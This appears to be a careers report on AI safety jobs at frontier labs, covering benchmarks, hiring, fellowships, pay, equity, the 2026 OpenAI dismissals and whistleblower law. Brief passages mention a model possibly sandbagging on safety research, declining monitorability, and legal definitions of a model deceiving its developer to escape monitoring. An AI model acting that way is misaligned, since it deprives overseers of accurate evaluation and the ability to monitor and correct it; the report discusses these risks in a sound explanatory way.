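RLHF has become a normal part of building a product. The Future of Life Institute gave it as an example of "immediate product safety" in its survey, separate from forward-looking research. Shah excluded improvements to RLHF when he considered how much Google had spent on its technical AGI safety team, although he called them clearly relevant. An engineer who works on RLHF could therefore count as safety staff in one survey and not in another.

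### Safety benchmarks that measure general ability

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. The researchers calculated how closely dozens of chat models' scores on each safety benchmark correlated with the models' general capabilities and the computing power used to train them.

Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. If models rank almost the same on a truthfulness test as they do in mathematics and general knowledge, a developer could raise its truthfulness score just by training a larger model, and announce the result as progress in safety. The researchers call this safetywashing.

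A property can still be important when the correlation is high, since people are better off with a truthful model however it became truthful. But a high correlation suggests that ordinary progress would improve the score anyway, so safety staff might do more good elsewhere. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to focus on improvements that help safety disproportionately. They also cautioned that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A test that gave random scores would also have a low correlation.

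The models in that study are now old, but results from 2026 are relevant to the same question. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol on many tests but was harder to monitor. Claude Opus 5.5 did very well in its audit but was less likely than other models to refuse malicious requests. Some safety properties can evidently get worse as models become more capable, which a single safety score would not show.

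Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated researchers is more encouraging by the standard of *Safetywashing*. The small models improved on all ten failures and, if anything, got slightly worse at following precise instructions, so a gain in general ability probably doesn't explain the improvement. But these are separate results on a few models, and they don't show how many current safety benchmarks would pass the 2024 test.

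### When a model does the research

The division between safety and capabilities jobs becomes less clear when models do much of the work in both. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day that quarter as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. Still, engineers on all teams presumably rely on the same assistant, so anyone who improves it helps both safety and capabilities work.

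If someone replaced the deception benchmark in Chen and colleagues' experiment with a mathematics benchmark, most of the automated researchers' software could look for ways to make models better at mathematics. An alignment researcher who makes that software search more efficiently has probably built a better tool for capabilities staff too.

The company then has to decide how to divide the automated researchers' time, and commercial pressure favours capabilities. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. This is a commentator's summary, but it suggests that alignment staff will face strong competition for automated researchers as well as chips.

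Models may also be worse at safety research than at capabilities research. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #194* in November that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. The cause could be that capabilities research has more benchmarks to train on, or that safety questions more often need judgement. The model could also be sandbagging, which would be much more worrying. If such a gap is common, giving both kinds of team the same model would speed up capabilities more than safety. That strengthens the case for OpenAI's plan to train specifically for safety-relevant abilities, even though it means safety staff do some capabilities work.

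### What an applicant can ask

Teams with "safety" in their names can do different kinds of work. In 2025 Google DeepMind was hiring for two such teams, AGI Safety and Alignment and Gemini Safety. Shah said the first was driven more by research and the second focused more on execution and implementation. Applicants had to choose one team for the first review, and the interviews differed. The following questions should help someone find out what a particular job involves.

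- What did the last person in this job, or the nearest colleague, do over the past three months? A description of actual weeks is harder to embellish than a mission statement.
- Would the company want this work done even if it had no concern about catastrophic risk? Making a model follow instructions better can reduce risk, but customers would demand it anyway.
- What result would make the manager call the year a success? Higher user satisfaction suggests product work, while a newly discovered failure or a tested safeguard suggests safety research.
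- When did the team's findings last delay a launch, change a training run or add a safeguard? A team that tests dangerous models should be able to give an example, even if it has to leave out the details.
- Who else uses the team's environments, graders and data? If the people who train the next model are the main users, the job may contribute more to capabilities than its title suggests.
- Who controls the team's computing power, and what happens to it in the weeks before a launch? A researcher who regularly loses chips to a training run will do less research than the advert implies.
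- Can managers move the team's staff to product work, and how often have they done so? Someone who joins to study deception could otherwise spend much of the year reducing unnecessary refusals.

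## How people are hired and what they are paid

Many safety jobs at frontier developers do not formally require a doctorate. OpenAI named no degree in its adverts for a head of preparedness, a preparedness researcher and a researcher in self-improvement safety. Google asks engineers on its AGI safety team for a bachelor's degree in computer science or a related field, or equivalent practical experience, and Anthropic has a similar rule for all full-time staff. Applicants still have to prove their ability in other ways, which vary by job.

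Machine-learning engineering probably qualifies people for the widest range of these jobs. Google wants three years' experience in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research. It prefers, but doesn't require, experience working on the safety of frontier models.

OpenAI calls earlier work in machine-learning research or alignment a bonus for its job in self-improvement safety. But it also asks for good judgement about research priorities, which is hard to show without having done some research, so experience probably matters more than the word "bonus" suggests.

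People from security or intelligence work have a different route into these jobs. OpenAI advertised for a *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* with deep experience of threat modelling, risk analysis or adversarial thinking, in a field such as national security. The threat modeller must also know alignment research and understand how AI model evaluations work, so a former intelligence analyst would have to study AI before applying. OpenAI listed biosecurity and cybersecurity as optional for the head of preparedness.

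Program managers need the least technical experience. In January 2026 Anthropic was willing to hire someone who could "quickly develop" a deep understanding of catastrophic risks from AI. A similar job at OpenAI, *Program Manager, Safety*, involves running the safety review process and bringing together input from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff.

Nationality can be a bigger obstacle than education. OpenAI's preparedness researcher job excluded even people who already had a US work visa. Anthropic sponsors visas for full-time staff where it can, but not for its fellows.

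### How Google DeepMind chooses its safety staff

Google DeepMind's 2026 post for its AGI safety team describes the whole hiring process. Applicants use separate forms for the United States and the United Kingdom, and the team strongly encourages them to attach a short note with one paragraph on why they would be good at the job and another on why they want it. Someone on the team reads the note and prefers blunt sentences or bullet points to corporate language.

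The note matters because a CV rarely shows whether someone cares about extreme risks from AI. An engineer with ten years in payment software, for example, would need to explain the change of direction. The team wants people who accept that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, though its members disagree a good deal about the details and the best plan. Shared beliefs help a team act quickly, but they also make it less likely to hire a skilled sceptic who would notice when the others were overestimating a danger.

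After reading the CVs and notes, the team invites some applicants to a short screening interview. The team designed this interview so that practising a lot gives little advantage, and it leaves out the programming puzzles that candidates for software jobs often rehearse. A fairly small number of applicants then have about four remote interviews on a range of topics.

Candidates can use AI coding agents without limit in all the engineering interviews. The team expects most people who don't use them to fail, because it mainly wants to know how productive someone will be with strong agents. These interviews presumably test whether a candidate can break up a problem, give clear instructions and spot mistakes in code they didn't write.

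Very few candidates reach the last round, a set of interviews that match them with a team. The whole process usually takes at least a couple of months.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not list interview stages in their adverts for preparedness researchers and policy program managers, though Anthropic has separate guidance on how candidates may use AI. Both describe more of the process for their fellowships. Anthropic's applicants go through a reference check, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion. OpenAI also required references for its fellowship. It closed applications on 3 May 2026 and promised an answer by 25 July, nearly 12 weeks later.

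### Fellowships

A fellowship gives someone new to safety research a mentor, a project and usually a paper to show employers. The main programmes had these terms in late 2026.

| Programme | Length | Support for the fellow | Support for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn cohort | 10 weeks, 28 September to 4 December 2026 | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $8,000 a month |
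| Anthropic Fellows Program | Four months; next cohort planned for January 2027 | $3,850 a week in the United States, under terms for cohorts from July 2026 | About $15,000 a month |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | Monthly stipend | Credits for using OpenAI's models |

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, is independent of the three companies, but some of their researchers act as mentors. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, up from two, and its autumn 2026 cohort was the first with a biosecurity track.

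MATS (2026) published an unusually detailed analysis of how it chose fellows for the previous summer cohort. About 2,200 people applied, roughly 600 reached the final stage and about 120 received offers, or one applicant in 18. A language model first removed people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then scored the remaining applications. For the track in experimental research, the score was

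0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS based half of the technical score on machine-learning engineering, 30% on ordinary software engineering and 20% on mathematics. It left the research score unchanged if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, but multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was in a neighbouring field and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one.

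If two applicants both get 8 out of 10 for research and 7 for everything else, the one with directly relevant experience scores 7.5 and the one from a distant field scores 5.9. MATS says it looks for talented people whom other programmes might overlook, but this formula disadvantages many of them. In the final stage, mentors' research groups ranked the people who had applied to them, so a newcomer who got that far could still impress a mentor.

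MATS fellows who do well can apply for an extension, normally with six more months of funding. About 80% of applicants in recent cohorts got one, according to MATS's *Summer 2022* page, which now describes the 2026 programme.

### Whether the fellowships cause the later jobs

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. More than 200 alumni are at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

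An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), reported that 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, but only 72 people, 46% of the alumni from the first four programmes, had answered. The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did. It is probably much nearer the top of that range, since people who apply to MATS already want this kind of work, but the survey can't establish that.

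A 2025 survey with 123 replies has the same problem. Its results by cohort are also too inconsistent to be much use. MATS gives the share of respondents at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+" in the text but 83% to 100% in the table.

The survey is more informative about how MATS might help. Respondents most often credited MATS with better research or technical skills (32 mentions), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). A stronger CV, connections and a reference can get someone a job even if they learned little. If the number of jobs is fixed, these three benefits may mostly change who is hired.

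These surveys don't show what the fellows would have done without MATS. Someone who beats 17 other applicants may well have found a safety job anyway. MATS could estimate its effect better by comparing the later careers of fellows just above the cut-off with those of applicants just below it. The two groups should have been about equally promising, so a large difference would be good evidence that the programme caused it.

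Anthropic's fellowship leads more directly to a job at the company that runs it. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows joined the company full time to work on safety. In an older version of its advert, Anthropic said over 40% had received a full-time offer. Both figures can be right, since some people turn offers down and the older figure covered fewer people. Anthropic had planned only 10 to 15 places for the first cohort.

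The fellowship quite likely caused many of these people to join Anthropic in particular. Over four months, the company's researchers see how a fellow works, which is better evidence than an interview. But Anthropic chooses people who are interested in a full-time job there, so the 35% is much weaker evidence that the programme brought anyone into safety research. Anthropic doesn't seem to publish how many people apply.

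Anthropic requires its fellows to be fluent in Python, but they don't need a doctorate, previous machine-learning experience or published papers. Fellows mostly use public models and tools, so their work doesn't depend on the company's internal systems. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from an American engineering school, lists tracks in reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems alongside safety and security. The first two may be closer to capabilities work, so applicants may want to check which track they are choosing.

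Students can apply, but the fellowship is full time, so most would have to take a term off or wait until they graduate. Some people instead start by working with an adviser at a frontier developer. Google DeepMind reports, without giving numbers, that many researchers its safety team advised now work on safety full time, either at Google DeepMind itself or at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK institute.

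OpenAI (2026) calls its fellowship a pilot, and the first cohort runs until February 2027, so there is no record yet of what fellows do afterwards. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset, but cannot use the company's internal systems. The fellowship is open to social scientists and privacy researchers as well as computer scientists.

### Advertised salaries

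The salaries below are base pay in the United States, before any bonus or equity. Some of the adverts carry no date.

| Company | Job | Date of advert | Base pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Head of Preparedness | 18 December 2025 | $555,000 |
| OpenAI | Technical lead, safety research | Undated | $460,000–555,000 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, self-improvement safety | Undated | $380,000–500,000 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, preparedness | 21 January 2026 | $310,000–460,000 |
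| OpenAI | Threat modeller, preparedness | Undated | $325,000 |
| OpenAI | Security preparedness lead, coding agents | 19 May 2026 | $293,000–405,000 |
| Anthropic | Lead of the Fellows Program | Undated, no longer recent | $210,000–425,000 |
| Anthropic | Program manager, Responsible Scaling Policy | January 2026 | $190,000–285,000 |
| Google | Engineer, AGI safety and alignment | 14 August 2026 | $174,000–253,000 |

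OpenAI pays its technical safety staff nearly as much as their managers. The top of the pay range in OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* equals the salary of the head of preparedness, and a researcher in self-improvement safety can earn within $55,000 of that salary. A security specialist can expect somewhat less, judging by OpenAI's *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* (2026).

Google's range is lower than OpenAI's, but Google also offers a target bonus of 15%, which would bring the total to between about $200,000 and $291,000. Part of the remaining gap may reflect seniority, since Google asks for only three years' experience.

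Anthropic's program managers earn less than most technical staff in the table but more than its administrators. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job, managing leaders' calendars and processing expenses, at $140,000 to $190,000. The range for a program manager starts at $190,000.

Base salaries don't show whether safety staff earn less than capabilities staff, because equity can be worth far more than a salary and the companies don't publish how much they grant each employee.

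### How equity works

Equity is part ownership of the company. Employees usually receive it as stock options or restricted stock units. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, so it gains value as the share price rises above that level. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share.

Both normally vest, meaning employees earn them gradually by staying. Someone with 4,000 units vesting evenly over four years would have earned 1,500 after 18 months and would usually lose the other 2,500 if they left then.

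An employee's joining date can affect their pay more than their seniority does. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report, gives the average exercise price of Anthropic's options in 2024 as $1.30. The company sold shares at $83 each when it listed in November 2026. An employee with 10,000 fully vested options from 2024 would therefore have gained $817,000 before tax. A new employee who receives stock units at the market price starts without this gain.

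Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026, so at least 82% of its staff joined in that period. Option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of that September, including about $73 billion on vested options.

It isn't clear how the company's employees share this wealth. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees could each have at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that 598 people other than the founders have more than $100 million each. Reuters could not verify either estimate, and neither separates safety staff from everyone else.

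### What Anthropic's listing changes for staff

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (WGCU, 2026), a report from the American public broadcaster NPR.

Before the listing, staff could sell shares mainly when the company arranged a sale. In a 2025 buyback, people with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Another sale followed in April 2026 at $25.91 a share, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). That price was little more than a quarter of the closing price seven months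 later.

Employees can now sell shares to the public, but only in stages. Those other than the founders could generally sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its annual results for 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the restrictions last up to 180 days for most holders, which would free the rest by mid-May 2027. The founders and the largest holders may have to wait a year. The terms vary between agreements, and the listing does not by itself make unvested equity vest sooner.

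Safety staff may also have fewer opportunities to sell their shares. People generally can't trade a public company's shares while they know something important about it that investors don't, and an unpublished finding that would delay a major launch could easily count. A program manager who sees every Risk Report early might therefore have fewer chances to sell than an engineer who works on the website.

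New employees may receive less equity than their predecessors. Marcelo Ballve, Sacra's head of research, expects Anthropic to offer equity at hiring only to the most sought-after recruits now that the company is public. If he is right, program managers would probably lose more than researchers, who have more bargaining power.

Anthropic also encourages staff to donate shares, and has offered to match some donations. Mowshowitz found that its prospectus describes a special class of shares for employees, allocated almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity. These shares pay nothing but carry votes on certain matters. Employees can use these votes, together with the founders, to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

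OpenAI's staff still hold equity in a private company, which is usually harder to sell and value than public shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI could list its shares as early as 2027. Google DeepMind's staff receive stock units in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has long been public, so they can normally sell the shares once the units vest. Alphabet makes each grant at its discretion, and receiving one doesn't entitle an employee to another.

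## Dismissals, resignations and the freedom to speak

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three deny this and call the accusation a pretext. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the *Wall Street Journal* first reported them.

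Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their work in their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak studied monitorability, including why it fell in GPT-6 Astra. He was also METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, worked on alignment evaluations and monitorability and took part in the same investigation. Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025 to help lead its work on safety cases.

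All three therefore held safety posts, though Wang's was partly organisational. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, gives her title as program manager. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a petition for pacing.

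### The investigation

On 1 September The Information published its article about Astra's less transparent design, and within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Hindustan Times reports that the security team called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones.

According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, of passing on the information. They asked to see the researchers' conversations with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni and Korbak had work reasons to talk to Greenblatt. He had drafted a proposal Balesni was promoting inside OpenAI, which called for AI companies to avoid opaque designs, and METR had hired him to help read the logs of the Hugging Face incident.

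The security officers found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a conversation if someone steals the phone. They also destroy the record that could have shown whether anyone leaked anything, which OpenAI could reasonably find alarming during a leak investigation. But deleting a message is not evidence that it contained a secret, and the researchers can no longer use the deleted messages to clear themselves.

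The three say that OpenAI gave them its reasons only orally or in general terms.

| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the person | The person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed sensitive details from what he shared |
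| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The three addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of The Information's article and pointed out that the article had hurt their own efforts. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree on limits to opaque designs, and a public row about one company's secrets makes such an agreement harder to reach.

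They recommended that OpenAI keep its models monitorable, keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, and let its researchers talk openly with outside safety organisations. They also asked for clear rules on such contacts, arguing that if OpenAI could dismiss people in October for conduct that was normal in September, nobody who remained could know what was allowed.

Before the letter became public, an OpenAI research leader wrote in a memo to staff on 7 October that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. In a public reply on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They promised to remain "extremely forgiving"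 of mistakes made in good faith, and declined to discuss the individual cases further.

OpenAI has since added a few details, none of them specific. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Later in October, a spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email itself. OpenAI may have objected to what Wang did with that access, but it hasn't said what that was.

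### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Both sides accept that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation, that some of them used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and that Wang opened an email meant for someone else. They also agree, at least in public, on all three recommendations in the letter.

OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether confidential information left the company and why the three were fired. The researchers say they never gave any confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information. In an X post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he had spent months warning about the loss of monitorability and believed OpenAI had fired him for it. OpenAI denies that safety concerns played any part.

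The public doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks they mishandled, who received it, which written rule they broke, or who gave The Information its story. Korbak and colleagues mention a rumour inside OpenAI that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but say that nobody at the company ever raised this with them.

Employers often have legal reasons not to publish details about former staff, though some commentators have treated OpenAI's vagueness as a sign of guilt. The company's account has also been fairly consistent. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which it already accused them of violating rules on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, which could cover both an executive's inbox and contacts with outsiders. OpenAI also had reasons to worry about leaks. The Free Press Journal mentions that a Saudi national was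 arrested that autumn for allegedly bugging the company's meeting rooms.

OpenAI's failure to give the three a written explanation is harder to defend, because privacy is no reason to withhold the details of an accusation from the person accused. Both accounts may be partly true, if the three broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less harshly against people who had caused it less trouble. Balesni, quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, said part of him hoped it was just a badly run investigation by people who were paranoid and short of sleep after a difficult summer.

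Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals give other staff a reason to avoid outsiders. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but one would expect such fear when nobody knows which contacts led to the three dismissals.

### What happened afterwards

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the case and asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked 11 groups of questions, including what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not seem to have published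 any.

In the same letter, the lawmakers repeat a more troubling allegation from the *New York Times*. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the two employees were free to speak and were right, but the company still didn't fix the problem. Protection from retaliation would not have helped them, because they lacked the power to change the tests.

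The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was one of the four organisations that signed assessment agreements with OpenAI on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise in September to give assessors the same access as employees.

Under its terms, Apollo Research, another of the four, can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That protection is useful, but the assessment still depends on employees being willing to talk, and Wang worries that they will be too frightened to tell assessors what is really going on.

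Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to the clear rule that the three asked for. In October, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR's embedded staff except in certain categories, including model architecture, so a researcher can know before a conversation which subjects to avoid. The architecture exception also gives some support to OpenAI's position, because even a company keen on outside assessment considers the design of its models too sensitive to share.

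### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over an alleged leak before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from that team to reasoning research. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked.

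In an interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's protection against espionage, especially by China, was too weak. He said that he shared it with the board after a major security incident, and that human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises the rest of his account, including his claim that before his dismissal OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety and about the Superalignment team's loyalty to the company.

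He said the leak was a brainstorming document about future safety measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment several months earlier. He considered it harmless and said that sharing such documents was normal at the time. He also said OpenAI told him that it had dismissed him, instead of giving him another warning, because of the security memo.

OpenAI disputes this. It told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security. It said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. OpenAI has not published the document he shared, so outsiders can't judge how sensitive it was.

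In both cases, OpenAI accused safety staff of leaking after they had annoyed senior people by raising concerns internally. The staff replied that they had shared only harmless material with outside researchers. The pattern is some evidence of retaliation, but part of it has a more ordinary explanation. Safety researchers exchange documents with outsiders much more often than capabilities researchers do, so even a company that enforced its rules fairly would catch them more often.

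### Equity and non-disparagement agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could also penalise former employees financially for criticising it, through non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise a company. These go further than confidentiality agreements, which protect only secrets, because they can forbid criticism of decisions that are already public.

OpenAI gave departing employees a release to sign that included a promise not to criticise the company. The promise had no end date, and the agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Under the company's equity documents, anyone who didn't sign within 60 days could lose their vested equity. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales in which staff sold their equity for cash.

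Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company later. Few people can afford to do that, so it is hard to know how many others who left before May 2024 had similar concerns but signed.

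Vox revealed the arrangement that month. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers and released people from existing agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and told the people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns.

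In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reproduced. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the companies over risks, to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked the companies not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That summer a group of senators sent OpenAI a letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, asking it to describe its protections against retaliation and to say who receives employees' reports.

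These changes removed the threat to vested equity, but an employee dismissed for speaking out still usually loses any unvested equity. Confidentiality agreements also remain in force. The bans on criticism in Google DeepMind's older British contracts are closer to the terms OpenAI abandoned.

### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which worked on defences against misuse. In his resignation letter of February 2026, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI and biological weapons. He wrote that he had often seen, both in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular commitment. He planned to write more and perhaps study poetry.

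Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September because he was shocked by METR's report on OpenAI's agents, which had come out a few days earlier. He warned publicly that some AI researchers believed their own products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. He was protesting against the whole industry more than against how Anthropic had treated him, and his resignation helped persuade the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to support pacing.

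Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist and the former head of its Mission Alignment team, held neither a technical safety post nor a capabilities post. When he left, he argued that people can also do safety work outside the frontier developers. Most of the experiment with automated researchers needed no inside access, which supports his view, but research on a new model's internal activity still depends on the developer.

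None of these three resignations closely resembles the October dismissals. Alex Turner's departure from Google DeepMind is perhaps the most similar, though his dispute was about the Pentagon contract, not a finding from his safety research.

### California's protection for safety staff

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, contains the most specific American protection for these jobs. It protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include injuries or deaths after a developer loses control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely.

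A preparedness researcher or a program manager who prepares Risk Reports would almost certainly qualify for the protection, and an alignment researcher who tests models for deception probably would too. A capabilities engineer who notices a danger may not, because the protection depends on the employee's responsibilities. Embedded evaluators from METR or Apollo work for another employer, so it doesn't seem to cover them.

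A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53, for example by making a false statement about catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

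The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish them for this or use a contract to prevent it. The list does not include journalists or outside research organisations.

Suppose a researcher finds that a model can help an amateur make a nerve agent, and her company plans to release it next week without a filter. SB 53 protects her if she tells her manager or the attorney general, but not if she sends the results to a friend at a university, even if the friend is better able to understand them.

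The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation and pay her legal fees.

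The law would offer Korbak, Balesni and Wang little protection for anything they said to Greenblatt or METR. It might protect their warnings to managers about monitorability if they had reason to think that losing it posed a specific and substantial danger, and were not just generally worried about the future. In court, OpenAI would then have to give evidence about the breach of trust it has declined to describe publicly.

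Staff outside SB 53's definition can sometimes rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a superior. But much of what worries people at AI companies isn't illegal, as the *Right to Warn* letter pointed out in 2024.

### Federal, European and British law

The United States has no general federal law to protect people who report dangers from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to their employer, a federal agency or Congress, even if nobody has broken a law. It does not appear to have passed. A narrower federal law protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud. It has covered Anthropic's staff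 since the company listed in November 2026, and they might be able to use it if Anthropic misled investors about the safety of its models.

A federal law could also weaken California's whistleblower protection. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic has been privately circulating a draft bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or get independent evaluations. Wiblin doesn't mention whistleblower protection among the rules the states would lose. But one of the two things a Californian employee may report is a violation of SB 53, so they would have much less to report if most of the law's duties disappeared.

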